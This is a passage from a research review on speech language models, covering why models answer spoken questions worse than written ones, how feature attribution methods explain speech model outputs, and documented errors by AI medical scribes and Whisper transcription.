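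In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the vectors for speech and text became similar in the middle layers (roughly layers 10 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni), and were more similar than when the researchers shuffled the text positions. A further test that avoided matching speech vectors to tokens fully supported this pattern for only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark.

Similarity predicted the gap poorly in the other two models. In LLaMA-Omni, CKA was high across most layers, yet it had the largest gap on SpeechMMLU. On BBH, Qwen2-Audio's CKA stayed at or below 0.13 in the middle layers, yet its gap was only 2.2 points in the main evaluation. However, the model was close to guessing with written questions too, so the small gap isn't a sign of good speech processing.

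Vectors that point in nearly the same direction can still produce different answers. Suppose each vector in a late layer had only two numbers. The first is large for any yes-or-no question, and the second is positive if the answer leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

- The written question gives (10, 1) and the spoken one (10, −1).
- Their cosine similarity is (10 × 10 − 1 × 1) ÷ 101 = 0.98, so they are almost parallel.
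- The output layer scores "yes" by adding the two numbers and "no" by subtracting the second from the first.
- The written question gets 11 for "yes" and 9 for "no". The spoken one gets 9 for "yes" and 11 for "no".

Most of each vector describes the type of question, while the answer depends on a small part that hardly affects the cosine.

To see when answers diverge, Hsu and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option minus that of its competitor at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. On 233 BBH questions that the model answered correctly only when they were written, this margin was 0.14 higher for text than for speech, averaged over the last six layers. On 107 questions that it answered correctly only when they were spoken, the margin was 0.23 higher for speech.

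This result is partly built into the design. The researchers grouped the questions by which version the model got right, so that version was likely to have the larger margin near the output. The late timing isn't conclusive either, because the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, and the cause of the difference could be in a much earlier layer than the one where it becomes visible in the margins.

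### Recalling a fact from speech

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* used activation patching to test which components of SpiritLM, an interleaved model based on Llama 2, causally affect factual recall. The researchers converted prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" to speech with a synthesiser. They added noise to the vectors for "Italy", which lowers the probability of "Rome". Then they restored the original activation of one component at a time and measured how much the probability recovered. If noise reduces it from 60% to 5% and restoring a component raises it to 25%, that component's effect is 20 percentage points.

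With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the text model it was built from. The effects were strongest at the subject of the sentence, especially in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, and at the last token in the upper layers. Training on speech had apparently left this mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although a slight effect remained around the subject. The paper concludes that the mechanism only partly carries over to speech.

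Part of the weakness could come from the measurement. A spoken name covers many more tokens than a written one, and the researchers seem to have restored each speech token separately before averaging the effects. If "Italy" takes up ten speech tokens, restoring one leaves nine noisy ones in place. Restoring the whole word at once would be a fairer comparison.

The effect also can't exceed the drop in probability caused by the noise. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 60% after a written prompt and 15% after a spoken one, every component will look weaker in speech, even if it does the same job. Dividing each effect by the total drop would correct for this. The synthetic recordings may also have been hard to understand, since a small version of Whisper transcribed them with a word error rate of 19%.

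### Forgetting and vector size

Training on speech can damage what a language model learned from text. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, separated this forgetting from the effect of spoken input. They built eight speech LLMs from four text models, using two training methods and 1,604 hours of synthetic questions. On average, the speech LLMs scored 25% lower on spoken questions than the original models did on written ones. Forgetting accounted for 8.8%, measured as the drop on written questions after speech training. The other 16.5% was the difference between written and spoken questions in the same trained model.

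Xiang and colleagues also found that the average vectors for speech and text pointed in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers while the distance between them grew. They interpret this as a divergence in the vectors' size. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* suggests that the same divergence could explain its weak patching results.

The distance between two vectors can grow even if their lengths stay equal. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.90 are about 4.5 apart. If both grow to length 100 and their cosine rises to 0.95, they are about 32 apart. Activations in these models grow with depth, so the distance would tend to increase anyway.

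Transformers also rescale each vector to a similar size before a layer uses it. In Qwen2-Audio, Hsu and colleagues found that speech vectors were up to 45 times as long as text vectors before this step. Afterwards, their lengths differed by at most 25%.

Size could still matter, because each layer adds its output to the vector as it was before rescaling. In the two-number example, suppose the written question gives (10, −1) and the spoken one (40, −4). Both favour "no", and they point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical. The next layer could therefore add the same output to both, such as (0, 2). The written vector would then become (10, 1) and favour "yes", while the spoken one would become (40, −2) and still favour "no".

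Measurements of the models don't fit this example well. At the last block of MiniCPM-o and Qwen2-Audio, the speech vectors were shorter than the text vectors, so additions would affect them more. When Hsu and colleagues changed the speech activations in Qwen2.5-Omni to match the average and spread of text activations, accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3% to 46.8% with the change at the input, and to 61.2% with the change at the last layer. Xiang and colleagues improved some spoken answers by adjusting the length or direction of selected speech vectors, but only on difficult cases from one test.

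Their other evidence is a correlation across training checkpoints. The similarity in direction explained 75% of the variation in the gap with the lighter of the two training methods and 39% with full fine-tuning. Both similarity and spoken accuracy tend to improve as training continues, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Long sequences and late answers

Speech also reaches the language model as a much longer sequence than text, with the same content spread over many similar vectors. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, tested whether this length matters. They kept the language model, Qwen3-4B, frozen, which rules out forgetting, and trained versions of the system that represented speech at rates from 50 down to 2.08 vectors a second. Every version had a budget of 600 bits a second, so each vector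 carried 12 bits at the highest rate and 288 at the lowest.

The best results on spoken questions came at 4.17 vectors a second, close to the average of 3.32 text tokens a second. Transcription was also best at intermediate rates. This is good evidence that length matters for a language model that can't adapt to speech. But shortening the sequence doesn't remove the gap, since the models that Xiang and colleagues built received only about ten vectors a second and still did much worse with speech than with text.

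Hsu and colleagues tried shortening the input to a finished model, Qwen2.5-Omni. On the 233 BBH questions that it had answered correctly only in writing, playing the recording 1.2 times as fast repaired 113 errors. Removing silences repaired 104, and merging similar speech vectors inside the model repaired 99. These repairs look impressive until one counts the new errors:

| Change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change in accuracy (points) |
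|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the speed | 151 | 129 | +2.2 |
| Silences removed | 139 | 126 | +1.3 |
| Speech vectors merged | 139 | 154 | −1.5 |
| Whisper transcript instead of audio | 219 | 119 | +10.0 |

Only the gain from the transcript was statistically significant. Many of the model's spoken answers seem so unstable that almost any change can flip them.

This instability fits the idea that the answer does not form properly in the last layers. In those layers, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over a median of 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. Concentrating the attention on fewer speech tokens increased the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, but by at most 0.033 on average, which changes the odds between them by about 3%. This measure also did not take into account which answer was correct. Attention was about equally spread out for correct and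 incorrect spoken answers, so the experiment provides little evidence that diffuse attention causes the errors.

### Testing the causes by closing the gap

If one of these causes is important, removing it should reduce the gap. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Besides rewarding correct answers, they tested a reward for making the internal activations for spoken questions point in the same direction as those for written ones. Another reward encouraged the model to give spoken questions answers similar in meaning to its correct answers to written ones. The results for a version of Phi-4-Multimodal, averaged over two multiple-choice tests, were:

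| Training | Spoken | Written | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 78.1% | 14.9 |
| None, but told to reason step by step | 70.1% | 78.5% | 8.4 |
| Correct answers, written questions only | 76.9% | 83.8% | 6.9 |
| Correct answers, both kinds of question | 73.2% | 81.0% | 7.8 |
| The same, plus similar activations | 75.8% | 82.2% | 6.4 |
| The same, plus similar answers | 78.7% | 83.6% | 4.9 |
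| The same, plus both | 79.6% | 83.6% | 4.0 |

Rewarding similar answers helped about twice as much as rewarding similar activations. In Qwen2.5-Omni, rewarding similar activations lowered spoken accuracy from 77.1% to 76.5%, while rewarding similar answers raised it to 77.7%. These differences are too small to mean much, since one of the tests had only 455 questions.

More surprisingly, training on written questions alone raised spoken accuracy by almost 14 points, although nothing in that training brought speech closer to text. Telling the model to reason step by step also removed nearly half of the gap without any training, much as listing the people helped with web of lies. Word error rates barely changed, so the model hadn't become better at recognising words. Writing out its reasoning may help because it lets the model work from its own text instead of the audio. Wang and colleagues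 report a recovery rate of just over 100%, but this compares spoken accuracy after training with written accuracy before it. After training, written accuracy was still 4 points higher than spoken accuracy.

Cui and colleagues changed the input instead, by giving the language model a transcript. The 7-billion-parameter version of their system, TextPro-SLM, had an average gap of 0.7 points on six tests, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.3 for a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. These gaps are relative to the original text model, so they include forgetting. On mathematics, the gap was 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. TextPro-SLM's largest gap was 10.9 points, on college mathematics, but the scores are consistent with a test of only 46 questions, where that gap would be five answers.

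TextPro-SLM also provides the clearest evidence of forgetting. Cui and colleagues trained it to imitate the original text model's answers while it learned to recognise emotion, accent and other properties of the voice. When they left out the imitation training, the average gap rose to 13.3 points. This version also received a transcript, so a mismatch between speech and text vectors can't explain most of that loss. The original Qwen2.5-7B, given the same transcripts without further training, had a gap of 3.6 points.

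The results of both attempts point more to problems with the form of the input and with reaching an answer than to a problem with vector size. Forgetting can be severe, but training that preserves the original model's answers seems to prevent most of it. Neither attempt isolates the effect of sequence length, because a transcript is both shorter than the audio sequence and more familiar to the language model. The frame-rate experiment suggests that length accounts for some of the benefit, and giving TextPro-SLM an artificially lengthened transcript could help show how much.

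## Explaining one output by the parts of the recording behind it

The evidence so far concerns patterns across many recordings. A developer investigating one misunderstood command, or a doctor who finds one wrongly transcribed dose, needs to know what in that recording led to the output. Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by its contribution to one output. Most use gradients or perturbations.

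### Gradients and perturbations

A gradient-based method calculates how much the output would change if each number in the input changed very slightly. This is fast, but it can miss important evidence. If the word "off" has already made a classifier 99.9% certain, a slightly louder "off" changes nothing, so its gradient is close to zero even though removing the word would change the answer. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by fading the recording in from silence and adding up the gradients along the way:

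$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $x'$ is silence, $f$ is the score for the chosen output, and $a$ runs from 0 (silence) to 1 (the full recording).

A perturbation-based method changes part of the recording and runs the model again. The simplest version, leave-one-out, silences one segment at a time. The relevance of segment $x_i$ to output $k$ is the drop in that output's probability:

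$$r(x_i) = f(k \mid x) - f(k \mid x \setminus x_i)$$

Suppose a voice assistant gives the intent "switch off" a probability of 0.96 for the command "turn the kitchen lights off". Silencing each word in turn might give these results:

| Silenced word | Probability of "switch off" | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| turn | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| kitchen | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| lights | 0.88 | 0.08 |
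| off | 0.31 | 0.65 |

"Off" matters most. The negative score for "kitchen" means the classifier was slightly more confident without it.

Leave-one-out fails when two words provide the same evidence. In "stop the music, turn it off", silencing "stop" might lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.94, and silencing "off" might lower it to 0.93, so neither word seems to matter. But silencing both might lower it to 0.20. LIME, another perturbation method, silences random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the results. If it gave equal weight to the four combinations of these two words, each word would get a score of about 0.38.

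Perturbation is slower than computing gradients, and whatever replaces the removed sound can introduce new evidence. When Gessinger and colleagues replaced a consonant with noise, their probes often classified the noise as a fricative. Silence can also mislead, because an abrupt gap resembles the closure in a *t* or *p*.

### Samples, frames or words

The number of scores in an explanation depends on how the recording is divided. One second of speech gets 16,000 scores if each part is a single measurement of air pressure, about 50 if it is a wav2vec 2.0 frame, and two or three if it is a word. *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025), a notebook for the Interspeech tutorial, lets users switch between these units for the same voice command. The frame scores appear as a jagged line and the word scores as a short bar chart.

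Many recognisers receive a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. With 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, one second has 8,000 points. Researchers often display the scores as a heat map over this grid. From a bright patch between 500 and 700 hertz, a phonetician might infer that the recogniser used the first formant, a resonance of the mouth and throat that helps distinguish vowels. Most other people couldn't connect the patch to anything they hear.

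Even an expert may learn little from a heat map about the reason for an output. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, argues that heat maps show where a model is sensitive but not which linguistic evidence supports its decision. A highlighted region might matter because of a vowel's quality, length or pitch.

Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, still recommend starting with the smallest units. They argue that an explanation should cover both time and frequency. Scores on the raw waveform show when something mattered but not which frequencies mattered, and telling "You got the joke right" from "You got the joke, right?" depends partly on pitch. They also object to choosing words as units in advance, because a recogniser may rely on shorter or longer stretches of sound. Instead, they propose combining the small units'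 scores into phones or words afterwards.

### Whether repeated runs agree

This proposal works only if the small-scale scores are reliable. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each of three tasks, with a different random seed each time. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, which of 40 speakers was talking, and the action, object and location in a voice command. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task, so the researchers expected the nine models for each task to rely on similar parts of each recording.

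For each pair of models, the study measured how much the top-scoring 20% of the input overlapped. Shuffled scores would overlap by about 20%. The study tested two gradient methods (plain gradients and integrated gradients) and two perturbation methods (LIME and feature ablation, which is similar to leave-one-out), and applied each to waveforms, spectrograms and the output of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers.

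With small units, the overlap was below 60% for most combinations, and LIME was often barely better than shuffling. Integrated gradients reached about 70% on gender when applied to the convolutional output, but results varied widely between pairs of models. Combining the scores within each word didn't help, and the overlap on voice commands stayed below 60%. Silencing whole words from the start raised the overlap substantially on commands, especially for the action and object, but didn't make the explanations of gender or speaker consistently reliable.

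These results are a serious problem for the plan to score small units first and combine them later. But agreement can be low even when the method is correct. A speaker's gender affects the sound throughout a recording, so two accurate models could rely on different moments, and a perfect method would then give different explanations. A better test would use recordings in which only one known segment reveals the answer. High agreement doesn't prove that a method works, since one that always highlighted the first word would produce perfect agreement.

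### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it seems right to a person. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) measured both for explanations made by silencing whole words. They used English and Italian voice commands and English recordings of acted emotion.

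They measured faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability after silencing the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the drop after silencing everything else, so a lower value is better. In the kitchen example, silencing "off" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.31 = 0.65. If "off" alone still produced a probability of 0.90, sufficiency would be 0.06. Pastor and colleagues averaged each measure over progressively larger sets of words. The results for LIME and for random scores were:

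| Task | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in English commands | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Intent of Italian commands | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Emotion in English | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The explanations clearly contain information about what the model used, but they work less well for emotion, which a speaker can express across a whole sentence. Pastor and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is closely related to the method, because both work by silencing words and measuring the change. If a model reacts badly to sudden gaps, that could affect both in the same way.

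One of their own examples may show such an effect. For "turn up the bedroom heat", the classifier correctly chose the action "increase". Silencing "up" lowered the probability of "increase" by 0.55, as expected, but silencing "the" lowered it by 0.26, slightly more than silencing "turn" did. The word "the" has no bearing on whether the heat should go up or down, so perhaps silencing it clipped the end of "up".

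The same study changed the pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation of each recording. In this example, added noise lowered the probability of "increase" by 0.44, averaged over several noise levels, and reverberation lowered it by 0.56. Raising the pitch lowered it by only 0.13, and pitch changes altered the model's predictions only when they reached three semitones. These scores measure how robust the output is, so a large score for noise doesn't mean that noise, or its absence, was evidence for "increase".

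Thirty-five people with some knowledge of machine learning judged how plausible the explanations were. All of them preferred the word-level explanations to random ones. Their plausibility ratings averaged 3.13 on a four-point scale for English commands and 3.37 for Italian ones. For the English commands, where each explanation covered three labels, participants overall preferred a table with coloured scores to plain highlighted words or bar charts. Random scores are a weak baseline, and a high plausibility rating doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone make a better decision.

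Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. When Pastor and colleagues combined the scores for all the English commands, the spoken word "pause" contributed to the action "deactivate", which makes sense, but also to "decrease", which doesn't. If the classifier really uses "pause" as evidence for "decrease", a faithful explanation has to highlight that word. A user might find that explanation implausible and would probably prefer one that hid the classifier's mistake, but the faithful explanation is more useful to a developer because it shows the mistake.

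### Comparing explanations with known timings

A recogniser produces a sequence of words or phonemes, so each one needs its own explanation. Researchers can check these explanations against TIMIT, a collection of American English sentences with hand-marked start and end times for every phone. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) ran recordings of one sentence, spoken by all 630 people in the collection, through a phoneme recogniser. They used LIME to rank the segments of each recording by their importance to each phoneme in the output, then checked how high the phoneme's own segment ranked.

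| Version of LIME | Correct segment ranked first | Correct segment in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Silences hand-marked segments anywhere | 40% | 62% |
| Silences hand-marked segments within a moving window | 49% | 76% |
| Silences equal 70-millisecond segments within a moving window | 86% | 96% |

A random ranking put the correct segment first in at most 3% of cases. Restricting the changes to a small window helped, presumably because distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme.

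The scoring rule may account for part of the jump from 49% to 86%. Almost 40% of the hand-marked phones overlapped more than one of the equal segments, and Wu and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if any of those segments ranked high enough. This makes little difference to the score of a random ranking, but it could greatly raise the score of a method whose mistakes are mostly one segment too early or too late.

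Hand-marked timings show when the speaker produced a sound, but the recogniser may also have used other parts of the recording. In the assimilation experiment by Pouw and colleagues, the sound after "thim" determined whether the recogniser wrote "thin". An explanation that highlighted the next word would have been faithful, but a comparison with the timings would have marked it as wrong. Such a comparison therefore partly tests plausibility.

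Earlier that year, Wu, Bell and Rajan had tried to explain whole transcripts in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023). Using three recognisers and 100 recordings, they looked for a small set of audio slices that was enough to reproduce each transcript. When the transcript had to stay exactly the same, one method needed 92% of the recording on average. Its explanations for different recognisers shared 98% of their slices, but two random selections of that size would share 92%. When the transcript only had to keep roughly the same meaning, another method needed 56% of the recording, and its explanations shared 74%. This overlap is further above chance, so it is better evidence of agreement, but explanations that cover more than half of a recording don't do much to identify which parts matter.

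### SPES and the sounds behind each word

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, introduced a method that explains each token separately and also scores the text written before it:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring points with similar energy, at three levels of detail (400, 500 and 600 patches a second for short recordings).
2. Blank about half of the patches at random, keep the earlier text unchanged, and run the recogniser again.
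3. Measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens have changed.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times, and give each patch the average change from the runs in which it was blank.
5. Do the same for the earlier tokens, with 2,000 repetitions.

For patch $j$, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{\sum_n r_n\,(1 - M_{n,j})}{\sum_n (1 - M_{n,j})}$$

where $M_{n,j}$ is 0 if the patch was blank in run $n$ and 1 otherwise. The change $r_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new probabilities, which is zero if they are identical.

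The researchers tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring points of the spectrogram, 5% at a time, and tracking the word error rate. If the scores are faithful, errors should rise quickly. The area under the error-rate curve, out of 100, was 92.5 for SPES, 71.4 for a version that blanked single points, and 65.0 for an older method that adds noise everywhere except in randomly placed bubbles.

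Fucci and colleagues assessed the maps' plausibility by comparing them with word timings and phonetic knowledge, without asking people to rate them. Scores were higher within a word's time span than outside it. For "so", frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where *s* has much of its energy, had high scores. For "no", scores peaked near 300 hertz, where *n* has much of its energy.

Some maps had no clear focus, mostly those for punctuation and the word "years", which often follows a number. The researchers conclude that SPES can show whether a token came from the sound or from the preceding text. This could be useful to a doctor, who might want to know that a dose came mainly from the text. However, SPES first rescales the audio scores and the text scores separately to the same average and spread, which removes the information about which had the larger effect overall. Comparing the raw changes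 would be more convincing, ideally after altering the audio and the text equally severely.

In *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025), SPES was the basis for a larger study of English sounds. The researchers used 2,191 TIMIT recordings that their recogniser had transcribed without errors, and kept the top 3% of points in each map. They then checked whether these included the frequencies that phoneticians consider important:

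| Feature | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First formant of vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant of vowels | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Third formant of vowels | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Fourth formant of vowels | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Energy peak of *sh* | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Energy peak of *f* | 20.3% | 8.4% |

The first two formants are also the most important for human listeners. The low match for *f* makes sense because its energy is spread over many frequencies. For sounds like *t* and *k*, the recogniser used the burst of air more than the closure before it.

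Part of this match could come from energy alone. SPES replaces a blank patch with the recording's average energy, which changes a strong formant more than a weak one, and the lower formants are usually stronger. Comparing formants with equally strong points elsewhere in the spectrogram would help separate the two effects. The difference between men and women for the first formant may also come from measurement, since formants are harder to locate in high-pitched voices. Because Fucci and colleagues excluded every transcript with an error, the results give little evidence of what a recogniser uses when it gets a word wrong.

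### Attention as a cheaper explanation

SPES is slow. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) needed about 27 hours on one graphics processor to explain their smallest model's output for three hours of speech, compared with two and a half minutes to produce the transcripts. They therefore tested whether cross-attention could serve as an explanation, since the decoder already computes it to bring in information from the audio.

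When cross-attention was averaged over heads, its correlation with SPES scores was 0.59 in the smallest model and between 0.49 and 0.63 in larger ones, depending on language and task. Papi and colleagues take this to mean that attention captures about half of what matters in the input. That is generous, because a correlation of 0.59 means the two sets of scores share only about 35% of their variation.

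The deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. Cross-attention scored 41.2, SPES scored 52.9 when reduced to one value per time slice, and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. Most of the gap between cross-attention and full SPES therefore comes from losing the frequency information, not from using attention.

Developers already use cross-attention to estimate when a speaker said each word. An explanation that lines up with the words looks plausible, so cross-attention could easily be more plausible than faithful, which is the reverse of the "pause" example.

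Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, try to make attention more faithful. Their method, LEAF-X, links each token to audio frames in Whisper large-v3 and in Canary-Qwen-2.5B, which connects a speech encoder to a language model. It gives more weight to attention heads that concentrate on a few frames:

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

$H$ is the entropy of a head's attention over $T$ frames, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. A head that attends to a single frame has a weight of 1, and one that attends equally to all frames has a weight of 0. LEAF-X then combines the layers based on how much the token's probability depends on each head and how much that probability falls when a layer's link to the audio is cut.

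LEAF-X scored 0.45 for Whisper on a deletion measure where lower is better, compared with 0.51 for SaCo, the best competing method, and 0.72 for LIME. The paper's summary reports a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but the improvement over SaCo on this measure is only 12%. The estimated variation between runs is 0.03 to 0.07, so the lead over SaCo may not be reliable. LEAF-X was also more stable than SaCo under small changes to the audio (0.78 against 0.72), by more than the variation between runs. The two methods matched the timing of words about equally well. Ranjan and colleagues didn't test the explanations with users and describe LEAF-X as a tool to support audits.

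Two other methods from 2026 explain models' descriptions of sounds. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) uses a model's activations to find the moments relevant to each token. It finds the relevant frequencies by removing one band at a time and measuring how much the token's probability falls.

MALT, by contrast, leaves the input unchanged. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) used it to divide each token's score among the audio, the video, the prompt and the text already written, with a remainder for other parts of the computation. The tokens came from captions by nine models that accept both sound and video. In the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, audio contributed more than video to 19% of the words that described a sound, such as "crying", but to only 5% of those that named its source, such as "baby".

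The contributions add up to the token's score with an average error of 0.11%, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. MALT credits the position from which the model reads information, even if that information came from somewhere else. If the model reads "baby" in its own caption before writing "crying", MALT credits the text, although "baby" may be there only because of the sound. Cascone and colleagues therefore also replaced the audio with silence and the video with black frames. The results mostly agreed with MALT, but the models sometimes relied more on one source when another was missing.

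### What a highlighted segment doesn't explain

When a recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", an attribution map might highlight the second syllable. It wouldn't show which components used that syllable, or whether the sound was unclear or the model lost the distinction later. Attribution could show that *les* affects the spelling of *livres*, but researchers needed value zeroing to find the layers where that information reached the noun.

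SPES scores also have no direction. A high score means that blanking a patch changed the probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the patch supported "fifty" or "fifteen". A doctor or developer would want to know which patches favoured each word. Researchers could measure how each patch changes the difference between the scores the model gives the two words. MALT already allows this comparison for whole sources such as audio and text, but not for particular frequencies within the sound.

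## Errors observed in deployed speech systems

Many recent reports of errors in deployed systems concern AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft a note for the patient's record. A scribe typically uses a speech recogniser to write a transcript and a language model to summarise it, so either can introduce a mistake into the note. About 30% of US physician practices use scribes, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*.

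### Wrong drugs and diagnoses in patients' records

In July 2026, England's official patient watchdog published a poll and 44 patients' stories in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, a health professional, had found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. At the end of August, the Guardian reported further cases from the watchdog. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four of them:

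- A scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", so the patient heard that they had a kind of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis.
- Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that has a similar name.
- A summary omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

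The similar drug name suggests a recognition error, but a language model can also substitute one similar name for another. The recogniser may have missed "null", or the summariser may have dropped it because "null demyelination" is an unusual phrase. The Next Web's article says that hallucination misled nobody in these cases, which is hard to reconcile with the Prozac note unless the recogniser transcribed some other word as "Prozac".

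Patients chose to send in these stories, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often scribes make mistakes. Patients may also not know that a scribe wrote their note. In Healthwatch England's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe, though in many cases there probably wasn't one. One patient said a letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

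### Twenty scribes and two test conversations

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave AI scribe vendors the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Of the 20 scribes the agency later approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy. Seventeen left out key mental health details in at least one consultation, including six that did so in both.

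The 12 of the 20 scribes that named the wrong drug did so in a test with only two conversations, so 60% is the share of products that made this mistake, not the share of notes that contain it. The test may also have been too lenient, because vendors produced the notes without supervision and could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best result. But the tools may have improved since. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organisation, noted that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

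Accuracy counted for 4% of the approval score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

Poor sound alone is unlikely to explain the wrong drugs, since every scribe received the same audio and eight did not make that mistake, although some of those eight may have left the drug out. The missing mental-health details look more like a summarising problem, because a recogniser would probably have had to lose whole phrases to cause them. The auditors did not report the intermediate transcripts, which could have shown whether recognition or summarising caused the errors.

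### Errors in the transcript and errors in the note

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* shows why transcription and summarisation need separate scores. Evaluators rated the transcript and the note from each of six scribes. Two scribes produced excellent notes from good transcripts, and another produced a good note from an excellent transcript. A summariser can apparently compensate for some transcription errors and add errors of its own.

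The form of an error sometimes suggests its source. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes several errors made by a scribe that cardiologists used in Dutch. The scribe wrote the drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and nebivolol as *patient rapporteert geen lol* ("patient reports no fun"). Both errors share sounds with the drug names, so the recogniser probably made the first mistake. In the second case, the summariser may then have turned a misheard word into a plausible clinical sentence. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. That error has no obvious origin in the sound and seems more likely to come from the summariser.

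Some errors arise before the speech reaches any model. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate errors, 10 in interpreting the patient and 10 in interpreting the clinician. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, 8 from the patient's speech and 3 from the clinician's. Another repeated 12, 10 from the patient's speech and 2 from the clinician's. Presumably the scribes could use the clinician's original words but depended on the interpreter for the patient's.

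Dictation avoids this ambiguity because most dictation systems have no summariser. In a November 2025 study that Dental Tribune describes, O'Kane and colleagues dictated 200 orthodontic records to ten speech recognition systems. Errors that changed the meaning and could affect care made up at most 4.15% of any system's errors, yet 66% of the transcripts from Dragon Medical One contained at least one. The lowest share of transcripts was 2%, for a system that used GPT-4o to correct its output. The systems also made errors on specialist words, and got "Essix", a brand of dental retainer, wrong 97.5% of the time. As with "fifty" for "fifteen", the transcripts can't show whether the encoder or the decoder caused the errors.

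Doctors are supposed to catch such errors before they sign a note. In *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, Elsayed (2026) concluded that time pressure and trust in a convincing draft can weaken this check. The study is a narrative synthesis, which groups findings from existing work into themes. It draws on literature from 2015 to 2025 and has no error rates of its own. It prompted news coverage in July 2026 about the need for human oversight of medical transcription. The University of Cincinnati's announcement of the study, *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* (2026), includes a claim of "80% less time charting" that comes from a television drama.

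### Invented text in Whisper's transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known audit of hallucination in speech recognition. It used interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In spring 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments of these interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service twice. Invented text often differed between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and Whisper had written more words than the speaker said, then checked those segments by hand.

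One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's transcript was roughly correct, but then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run, Whisper added a different cooking instruction.

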